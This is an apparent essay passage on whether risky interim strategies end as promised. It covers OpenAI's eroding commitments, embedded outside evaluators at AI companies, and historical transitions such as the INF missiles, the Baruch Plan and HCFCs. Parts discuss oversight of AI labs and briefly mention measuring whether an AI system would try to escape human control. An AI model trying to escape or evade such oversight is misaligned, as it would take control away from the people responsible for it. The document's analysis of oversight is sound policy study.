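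By 2025 the clause had arguably become relevant. Altman wrote that January that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, and Amodei, who had left OpenAI to start a safety-focused company, thought something similar could arrive as early as 2026. OpenAI published no assessment of whether the clause applied. A defender can say that it was meant for a world with one clear leader, since two roughly level companies could each ask the other to stop.

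In March 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit company under the non-profit's control, saying it would need billions of dollars that donors wouldn't give. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their money, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, with the rest going to the non-profit. The cap was a real limit fixed in advance, but it restricted only what investors could take, when the relevant risk was how fast and how dangerously OpenAI could develop AI. Critics also thought the cap was too high to matter.

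The arrangement appeared to have an exit that others could trigger. The non-profit's board controlled the company, and most directors could not hold a stake in it. On paper, in October 2023, this looked like OpenAI's strongest safeguard. A month later the board dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid", but had to take him back within days. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him, but they couldn't run the company without its staff. Many employees were about to sell shares at a high price, and the staff were ready to move to Microsoft.

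OpenAI says the safeguard misfired. A law firm that reviewed Altman's firing found that it resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and that his conduct did not require his removal. This may be right, but the board's power would still have failed its first real test, and a better reason for using it might not have changed the staff's minds.

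In July 2023, OpenAI made a commitment that nearly passed several tests. It promised a new team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far and gave it four years to solve the alignment of superintelligence. The team lasted ten months. Jan Leike, one of its leaders, resigned in May 2024, saying that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI said it was moving the work into its other research teams.

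In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to turn the company into a public benefit corporation that the non-profit would no longer control. Former employees and other critics protested that this would remove a protection promised to the public. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the non-profit would keep control. The restructuring in October abolished the profit caps and gave the non-profit about 26% of the company, compared with about 27% for Microsoft. The non-profit still appoints the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt a release.

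OpenAI argued that the caps had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but not in a world with many strong competitors. It also argued that a stake worth about $130 billion made the non-profit one of the richest charities in history. Critics replied that the non-profit had given up its claim to everything above the caps just as that claim was starting to look valuable, and that nearly the same people sat on the boards of the non-profit and the company.

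An observer who applied the tests at each date would also have been missing a good deal:

| Date | What the public could see | What came out later |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | A non-profit that encouraged its researchers to publish | Within weeks, a founder wrote privately that OpenAI should share less of its science as AI got closer (published 2024) |
| April 2018 | A charter that put humanity ahead of investors | In 2017 the founders had discussed a for-profit company and fought over who would control it (published 2024) |
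| July 2023 | A fifth of computing power promised to alignment | The team reportedly never received that share (2024) |
| November 2023 | A board that accused Altman of a lack of candour | According to the director Helen Toner, the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter (2024) |

These facts became public through a lawsuit, resignations and journalism, not through regular reports that OpenAI had to make. The most important ones took seven or eight years to come out.

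By the end of 2025, OpenAI had abandoned most of the limits that outsiders could measure. It was publishing much less of its research, had removed the profit caps, and had closed the team that was supposed to get a fifth of its computing power. Non-profit control survived, in a weaker form, largely because two public officials insisted on it. This fits drift better than a crossing that is going to plan. The founders may still have been sincere, since each change had a defensible reason at the time, as each decision about the O-rings did. OpenAI may yet build AGI that benefits everyone, but its early promises no longer give outsiders much reason to expect it.

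### Evaluators inside the company

If outsiders learn the important facts years late, one remedy is to put some of them inside the company, like the embedded evaluators with employee-like access in Amodei's September plan. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why ordinary testing isn't enough. Evaluators have usually seen a model shortly before release, but the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development. A model can do serious harm inside the company before anyone outside has tested it, and much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, which testing the finished model doesn't examine. Apollo isn't neutral, since it wants to do this work, but its argument is sound.

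Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outside evaluators this kind of access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started work with that access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) puts the team at six people. According to Сизов, Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in a few categories defined beforehand, such as customer data and model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

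METR's first results show some of what such a team can find. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes eleven weeks of work by the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, who held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. The team estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved on one index 1.9 times as fast as before (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI itself.

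METR also checked one of Anthropic's own intermediate signs. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 for one leading indicator from the private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

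The public statement wasn't false, but it would have led a reader to think Anthropic was further from the threshold than it was. When a measurement is uncertain, a company can stay just below its threshold for a long time by reporting the central estimate. That would be harder if the company had to act whenever the upper end of the range crossed the threshold.

This episode also bears on the harshest criticism of the arrangement. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has strong social ties to people at AI companies, and Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would disqualify many of its staff. METR refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their models, which is worth money. Part of its funding can be traced to donors who have invested in Anthropic. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, and Anthropic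 can end METR's access at any time.

Gyges wrote this in September, before METR published its findings. METR was willing to contradict Anthropic about the threshold, which is some evidence that friendship hasn't silenced it. The point about power is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place in banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. METR can tell the public that something is wrong, but it has to rely on others to act.

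In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control. AI evaluators mostly have to use judgement, whereas accountants can check a company's books against agreed standards. METR says much the same of its own work, writing that a lot of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Cotra therefore wants the evidence itself to be public so that other researchers can argue about it, which conflicts with Anthropic's wish to keep it from competitors.

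Evaluators can do better on questions of fact, such as whether a safety team got the computing power it was promised. An evaluator at OpenAI in the autumn of 2023 could have answered that question and told the public how much the board knew.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces a second group of evaluators but acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay for them. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use AI, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with developers.

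OpenAI's version shows how quickly a promise can weaken while the rules are loose. On 12 September, Altman pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of all four choices but says the terms fall short of the pledge. OpenAI's announcement didn't mention the pledge and presented the agreements as fulfilling the weaker White House accord. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so full access may still come. Observers who recorded the September pledge can check whether it does, but those who compare each announcement only with the previous one will probably see steady progress.

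More access alone won't make up for a lack of power to act. Suppose embedded evaluators have an 80% chance of noticing that a plan is failing and a 70% chance of being able to publish what they found, and that someone with authority then acts 20% of the time. Their work would have about an 11% chance of stopping the plan. Access that let them notice every failure would raise that only to 14%. If a law raised the chance of action to 60% by requiring the company to halt training until a regulator had reviewed a serious finding, the chance of stopping the plan would be about 34%.

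## What past transitions show

Evaluators inside an AI company see a plan only while it is under way, but historians can also see how older plans ended, sometimes with records from both sides. In the five cases below, all from the last century, the exit from the worse state came anywhere from roughly on time to about 60 years late.

### NATO's missiles

In the 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three nuclear warheads that could hit Western Europe but not the American mainland. West European governments feared that an American president might not risk American cities to answer an attack that hit only Europe. NATO (1979) therefore announced both that it would put 572 American missiles in Western Europe (108 Pershing IIs and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles) and that the United States would offer the Soviet Union talks on limiting such weapons.

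The concession was mostly about speed. NATO planned to reduce the number of American warheads in Europe by withdrawing 1,000 older ones and fitting the 572 new ones within the lower total. But a Pershing II could reach Soviet targets in minutes. In *The Reward of a Thing Well Done Is to Have Done It*, Gassert, Geiger and Wentker report that NATO's experts put the flight at 15 to 20 minutes, while Moscow and Western peace movements said 5 to 8. Much of the difference between these estimates came from Soviet warning systems, which needed about ten minutes to confirm a launch.

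NATO set no date for withdrawing the missiles. It said only that it would review how many it needed in light of what the talks achieved. In November 1981 President Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. Moscow refused. The first American missiles arrived in November 1983, and the Soviet negotiators walked out.

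Four years later, Reagan and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and it did set deadlines. According to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, both countries had three years to destroy everything the treaty covered and 90 days to move their deployed shorter-range missiles to destruction sites. They exchanged lists of sites and missiles, updated the lists every six months and let each other's inspectors check them. Because the Soviet Union had more to destroy, the treaty set equal interim limits rather than equal cuts. By the end of May 1991, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, of which 1,846 were Soviet.

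That was only 3% to 4% of their nuclear arsenals, as Gassert and colleagues point out, and the treaty let both countries keep the warheads.

### Did the missiles cause the treaty?

According to Kieninger, the 1979 decision rested on the premise that lasting arms control had to start with an arms build-up. Many people think events proved this right. George Bush claimed in 1992, "We said 'peace through strength,' and it worked." Gorbachev gave this view some support when he wrote in his memoirs that the treaty had removed a pistol held to his country's head.

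But the first effect of deployment was to end the talks. Granieri, in *It’s Only Easy in Retrospect*, says that it contributed to the collapse of détente, the earlier relaxation of tension between the superpowers, and that few people predicted the treaty. Historians who doubt that the missiles caused it offer several other explanations:

- Soviet thinking was already changing. Svetlana Savranskaya and Thomas Blanton, whose chapter Gassert and colleagues summarise, find that by the mid-1970s Soviet planners had realised that a nuclear war in Europe would cancel out their advantage in ordinary forces. In their account, the 1979 decision left less room for new ideas.
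- Public protest pushed both governments. Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, cites notes from a Politburo meeting in February 1987 at which Gorbachev proposed separating the missile talks from the dispute over American missile defence. He called this a response to public opinion around the world.
- Reagan's goodwill mattered more than his weapons. Leffler (2018), in *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War*, argues that his sincerity and his wish to negotiate reassured Gorbachev.

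Moscow refused the zero option in 1981 and accepted it in 1987. In between, the American missiles arrived and Gorbachev came to power, so we can't fully separate the effects of the two from this case alone. Still, the Soviet leaders before Gorbachev faced the new missiles for over a year without accepting the zero option, and in December 1988 Gorbachev announced that he would cut his armed forces by 500,000 troops without asking for anything in return. He might well have given up many SS-20s anyway, but the Pershings gave him a strong reason to do it soon and to accept a treaty that made his side give up more than twice as many missiles as the Americans. If that is right, NATO's plan worked partly because of a Soviet leader whom nobody in NATO had foreseen in 1979.

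Some of the plan's sponsors never wanted to give up the missiles, but a public promise held them to it. Wittner quotes Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, recalling that she had accepted the zero option in the hope that the Soviets would refuse it. Caspar Weinberger, the American defence secretary, at first worried that they would accept. But NATO had told voters for years that the missiles were there to be traded away. In February 1987 the British foreign minister told his German counterpart that he had reservations about the zero option, but that NATO couldn't reject it while the 1979 decision stood. George Shultz, the American secretary of state, thought backing out would be "political dynamite".

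### How close the crisis of 1983 came to war

In November 1983, shortly before the first Pershing IIs became operational, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which its commanders practised releasing nuclear weapons. Historians disagree sharply about how Moscow interpreted it.

*The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) contains a formerly secret report that a presidential intelligence board wrote in 1990. Drawing on hundreds of documents and more than 75 interviews, the board concluded that the United States might inadvertently have put relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger". Soviet forces had moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would fire them and grounded nearly all flights for a week, probably to keep aircraft ready for combat. An American general, Leonard Perroots, decided not to raise the alert level in response.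 The board thought he had acted correctly, but on instinct, because nobody had told him what the Soviet moves might mean.

In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Miles used archives from across the former Soviet bloc and reached the opposite conclusion. East German and Czechoslovak intelligence understood that this was an exercise and knew its script. A spy inside NATO's headquarters reported no sign of preparations for war. The Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved to nuclear weapons. The Politburo's next meeting dealt only with domestic matters, and officials who would have known about any plans for a first strike later denied they existed.

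Miles has the better evidence about what Soviet leaders intended. Retired officials have reasons to make themselves look calm, but they don't control what East German files contain. The board's report is more useful on the danger that armed forces on alert might have started a war that no leader wanted. American intelligence was slow to notice the alert, and the president's daily briefings never mentioned it during the exercise. In September, a Soviet warning system had mistakenly reported an American missile attack, and the duty officer had dismissed the alarm. Miles takes this as a sign that Moscow didn't expect an attack, which seems right, but shorter missile flight times would have left the next officer less time to judge an alarm.

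War was probably not close. Nobody can say whether the added risk over those years was nearer to one in a hundred or one in ten thousand, and that matters a great deal in judging whether NATO chose well. (It also isn't clear how much of the risk to blame on the new missiles, since NATO held similar exercises every year.)

### What the treaty's end implies

The treaty was in force for just over 31 years. The Obama administration publicly accused Russia in 2014 of developing a missile that violated it, and the United States formally withdrew on 2 August 2019, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. Germany agreed to buy American Tomahawk cruise missiles in July 2026, according to Bulleri's (2026) *Deutschland kauft Tomahawk-Marschflugkörper in den USA*. NATO's cruise missiles of the 1980s were a ground-launched version of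 the Tomahawk. Arms Control Wonk's *How the INF Treaty died* covers events up to the new Russian missiles in Belarus.

Gassert and colleagues give two foreseeable reasons for the treaty's decline. It bound only America and Russia, so China was free to build the weapons they had given up. Although the ban was permanent, inspections stopped in 2001, and for the next 18 years the two countries had to judge each other's compliance from a distance. Anderson and Nelson (2019) conclude that negotiators should design agreements that can adapt as circumstances change.

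NATO accepted several years of extra danger, and Europe then had nearly three decades without these missiles, so the exit was not a failure. But leaving a worse state doesn't guarantee staying out of it, and people need a way to keep checking for the weapons as long as they can be built.

### The Baruch Plan

NATO's missiles gave each side something to trade, but in 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. It offered to give them up once a system of international control was working, and would keep its temporary monopoly until then.

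Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who helped direct American science during the war, thought the American and British lead in atomic weapons would last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. They believed only an international agreement could prevent an arms race after that. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, about four years after the first American test.

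Bernard Baruch presented the American proposal for international control of atomic energy to the United Nations on 14 June 1946, in a speech reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). A new authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, from uranium mining onward, and would have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives. It would inspect and license all other atomic activities. Baruch estimated that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months. Punishment had to be fast, so the plan would not let any country use its Security Council veto to protect itself.

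The plan's weakness was the order of its steps. The authority would begin by finding out where all the world's uranium was, so the Soviet Union would soon have to open its territory. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only when an "adequate system" was in operation. If the process broke down halfway, the Americans would still have their bombs and would know much more about Soviet mines and factories. Baruch said that the authority's charter should define the stages, but he proposed no dates. He also made the whole American contribution subject to his country's "constitutional processes", which in effect let Congress decide whether the conditions for giving up the bombs had been met.

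Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order. Every country would first ban the bomb and destroy its stocks within three months, and discuss controls later. The Soviet Union had no bombs to destroy, and the Americans would have had to rely on its word. Gromyko rejected the American plan on 24 July. Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021) cites as a reason the proposal to decide by majority vote, when America's friends held most of the votes. That month the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its stock grew from roughly ten bombs in 1946 to around two hundred by 1949.

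Historians mainly disagree about whether any offer could have succeeded. Some blame Baruch, whose demand to suspend the veto gave Moscow an easy reason to refuse. Others think Stalin would never have let foreign inspectors into the country. The Soviet papers in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* support the second view. They show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the negotiations closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had also ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb.

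The Americans could have tested Soviet intentions without giving up much by pausing bomb production for six months or postponing the Bikini tests. They did neither, so nobody can be sure what the Soviets intended. Any plan for joint control of AI faces the same problem of who gives up what first.

### Substitutes for the gases that damaged the ozone layer

In the next case, the interim state was better than the one before it, so it was a compromise but not a real dip. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. Industry wanted replacements that worked in similar equipment, and the most convenient were hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which also damage ozone, but much less. A tonne of HCFC-22, the most common, does about a twentieth as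 much harm to the ozone layer as a tonne of the worst CFCs.

HCFCs might have continued to do a twentieth of the harm forever, or their use might have grown until it cancelled the gain. So in 1992 the protocol's members added HCFCs to the list of controlled gases and required rich countries to phase them out in steps by 2030. In 1995 they set a final date of 2040 for developing countries, and in 2007 they moved the main cuts forward. Luke Western and colleagues reported in 2024 that the damage HCFCs could do to ozone had peaked in 2021, about five years earlier than expected.

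Several arrangements made the dates believable. The protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, and rich members paid into a fund that covered developing countries' extra costs. Scientists could check compliance by sampling the air. In 2018 they noticed that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions then fell.

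Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced many of the HCFCs. They don't harm ozone, but they warm the climate, and a common one traps about 1,400 times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. In 2016 the protocol's members agreed to phase down HFCs too, which made them a second temporary solution. Most countries will have until the mid-2040s to finish. A carbon-credit scheme also gave some factories a reason to keep making HCFC-22, because they could earn more from destroying an HFC by-product than from selling the HCFC-22.

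Historians disagree about whether the substitutes were necessary. The usual defence is that governments would not have agreed to give up CFCs so quickly without a replacement. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that DuPont, the largest producer, came to support regulation partly because it expected to profit from the alternatives. But once a compromise is on sale, people have less reason to look for a direct route, which existed for at least one product. In the early 1990s Greenpeace and an East German manufacturer introduced a refrigerator that ran on hydrocarbons, which don't harm ozone and barely affect the climate. American regulators didn't approve such refrigerators for homes until 2011, partly because hydrocarbons are flammable.

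### The valley of transition in Poland and Russia

Economic reform after communism made conditions temporarily worse. In *Democracy and the Market* (1991), Przeworski described a "valley of transition" between the old system and a market economy, during which he expected people to consume less. He expected radical reform to make the valley deeper but shorter than gradual reform would.

Przeworski was mainly concerned with whether democracies could get through the temporary hardship of economic reform. Voters might accept a radical programme while they trusted that it would work, then lose confidence as prices and unemployment rose, and demand that the government slow down. He expected reform to proceed in fits and starts. He also thought radical programmes would usually get further than gradual ones, even where voters would have preferred a gradual one, because much of the change would be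 hard to undo by the time people lost patience.

Poland freed most prices on 1 January 1990, and Russia did so two years later. The figures below are approximate and follow the growth rates that the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development published in the 1990s:

| Year | Poland's output (1989 = 100) | Russia's output (1989 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 82 | 91 |
| 1993 | 88 | 71 |
| 1996 | 104 | 58 |
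| 1998 | 117 | 55 |

Poland's economy shrank for two years and passed its 1989 level in 1996. Russia's reached its low point in 1998 and didn't recover fully until about 2007. Poland's yearly shortfalls added up to about two-thirds of a year's output at the 1989 level, while Russia had lost about two and three-quarter years' worth by 1998 and was still losing more. These figures exaggerate the fall in living standards, because communist factories made many things that nobody wanted and new private businesses often hid their income. But people did suffer, and Russian men's life expectancy fell from about 64 years in 1990 to under 58 in 1994.

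In October 1991 President Yeltsin told Russians that life would get worse for everyone for about half a year and that the economy would stabilise by the autumn of 1992. Stabilisation took years longer, and nobody had the means to hold him to his timetable.

Economists still argue about why Poland and Russia fared so differently. Critics of "shock therapy" say that Russia freed prices and sold state companies before it had courts and regulators that could cope. Its defenders answer that Russia never carried it out, because the central bank soon went back to printing money and insiders blocked the rest of the reforms. Speed alone explains little, since both countries began with a shock. Vladimir Popov argued in 2000 that inherited distortions and the collapse of state institutions explain the falls in output better than the pace of reform does. Poland also had more outside help. Creditor governments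 agreed in 1991 to cancel half of its debt to them, and the hope of joining the European Union gave politicians of all parties a reason to continue the reforms.

Polish voters lost patience, as Przeworski had expected, and in 1993 they gave power to a party of former communists. The new government slowed some privatisations but kept the market economy, and growth sped up. Voters who were angry about the hardship could replace the government without ending the reforms.

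### Six years of tutelage

Sun Yat-sen, who founded the Kuomintang (the Chinese Nationalist Party), thought people who had always lived under emperors couldn't move straight to democracy. In 1924 he proposed three stages. The army would unify the country, the party would then rule alone while it taught citizens to govern themselves, and finally the people would elect a government under a constitution. During the middle stage, which he called "political tutelage", each county would elect its own officials after it had counted its people, surveyed its land, built roads and trained its citizens to vote.

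The Kuomintang took control of most of China in 1928, and the next year it set the length of tutelage at six years. That deadline passed in 1935. The party published a draft constitution in 1936 but postponed the assembly meant to adopt it, and in July 1937 Japan launched a full-scale invasion. The constitution finally took effect in December 1947. Within five months, emergency provisions adopted because of the civil war with the Communists had freed the president from many constitutional limits. The Kuomintang lost the war in 1949 and retreated to Taiwan, where it ruled under martial law until 1987.

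Taiwan held its first direct presidential election in 1996, 61 years after the original deadline, and the Kuomintang lost the presidency four years later. Between the deadline and that first election, the government jailed or executed thousands of political opponents. Legislators elected on the mainland in the 1940s kept their seats until 1991, on the grounds that their voters were under Communist rule and couldn't replace them. Democracy also reached only a small part of the population Sun had planned it for. In 1949, about one in 70 people in China and Taiwan lived on the island.

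Historians disagree about whether tutelage helped. Linda Chao and Ramon Myers, in *The First Chinese Democracy* (1998), give the party's leaders much of the credit and point out that they allowed local elections from 1950. Tun-jen Cheng (1989) puts more weight on a new middle class and the opposition it led. The United States, on which Taiwan depended for weapons, was also pressing for reform by the 1980s. The local elections are the best argument for tutelage, because they gave voters and opposition politicians practice. But the party could have held them without jailing its critics, and Sun's plan doesn't explain why the last stage came in the 1990s instead of the 1950s.

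A long delay like this is hard to challenge while it is happening. The party that benefited from waiting also decided when the country was ready, and nearly every decade after 1931 had a real emergency that could justify a few more years.

### What separated the cases

| Case | Promised end | Who could enforce it | Who could check | Who bore most of the costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO's missiles | None in 1979; three years under the 1987 treaty | Each superpower, by keeping its own missiles | American and Soviet inspectors, until 2001 | Europeans, of whom only those in the West could vote |
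| Baruch Plan | When controls were "adequate" | In practice, only the United States | Nobody | Countries without the bomb |
| HCFCs | 2030, or 2040 for developing countries | Treaty members, through trade and aid | Anyone who could sample the air | Producers and users, with help for poorer countries |
| Poland | No firm date | Voters, creditors and later the European Union | The public | Workers who lost their jobs |
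| Russia | Autumn 1992 | Voters and lenders, but weakly | The public | Workers, pensioners and savers |
| Tutelage | 1935 | Nobody outside the party until the 1980s | The public, at great personal risk | Everyone the party ruled |

Setting a date for the end of the worse period achieved little by itself. Yeltsin and the Kuomintang both set one and missed it by years. The HCFC phase-out dates have held so far because they were obligations to other governments, which could restrict trade or withhold money. A company's promise to slow down once its models reach a certain level of capability is more like Yeltsin's unless someone else can penalise the company for carrying on.

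Outside enforcement worked best when those subject to it also had something to gain. Poland had the prospect of joining the European Union, and developing countries received money for giving up HCFCs. The Baruch Plan, by contrast, would have required the Soviet Union to give up its secrecy at the start and wait until the end for its main benefit, with its rival deciding when to provide it.

Checking mattered most between enemies. Reagan and Gorbachev came to trust each other somewhat, but they still sent inspectors to count missiles. Checking was also much easier in these cases than it would be with AI. Inspectors can count missiles, and instruments can detect a banned gas in the air thousands of kilometres away, but a better training method leaves no such trace. Checking wasn't always enough, either. The Russian public knew that the promised recovery hadn't come, but this knowledge didn't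 speed it up.

The people harmed by the worse state seldom decided how long it would last. The main exception is Poland, where voters who had lost their jobs could remove the government within four years. In Russia, those who gained early from reform had little reason to finish it, a pattern Hellman found across the former communist countries. Taiwan's elderly legislators had even less reason to complete their country's transition. AI is closer to the cases of Russia and Taiwan, since most of the people who would suffer from an accident have no vote in the companies or countries taking the risk.

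### What five cases can't show

These cases provide almost no evidence about how often such transitions succeed. Even with three successes in a random sample of five, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%. These cases are also not a random sample, since they are famous and each was chosen because it illustrates something.

Famous cases probably make the strategy look more successful than it is. Suppose 20 of 100 attempted transitions succeed. If historians write about 90% of the successes but only 25% of the failures, because failures look like ordinary bad policy or ended too early to get a name, readers will find 18 successes and 20 failures. The success rate will appear to be 47% instead of 20%.

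Near-disasters are also easy to miss. The intelligence board said it would probably never have studied the 1983 crisis if Perroots hadn't written a letter of complaint as he retired. Without that letter, NATO's plan would look safer today than it does. The board's report stayed secret for 25 years, and the National Security Archive spent 12 of them trying to get it released. Officials told the archive's lawyers that they had lost a memo in which Perroots described what he had seen, but State Department historians later found it.

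When a plan that risks total catastrophe succeeds, the survivors can't tell from that success whether the risk was 5% or negligible. If NATO's missiles had carried a 5% chance of nuclear war, there would still have been a 95% chance that people today would look back on them as a success.

AI may also move faster than any of these cases did. The INF negotiations took six years. Even after Gorbachev dropped his main condition in February 1987, the two governments needed more than nine months to agree on a text and another three and a half years to destroy the missiles. Amodei fears that dangerous swarms of AI agents could be 6 to 12 months away. Russia in 1992 and China in 1935 could survive a missed deadline, though with terrible harm, because neither problem grew more capable while people argued about it. The successful exits also relied on institutions that had years to learn. The protocol's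 members, for example, corrected their first compromise five years after signing and their second nearly three decades after signing.
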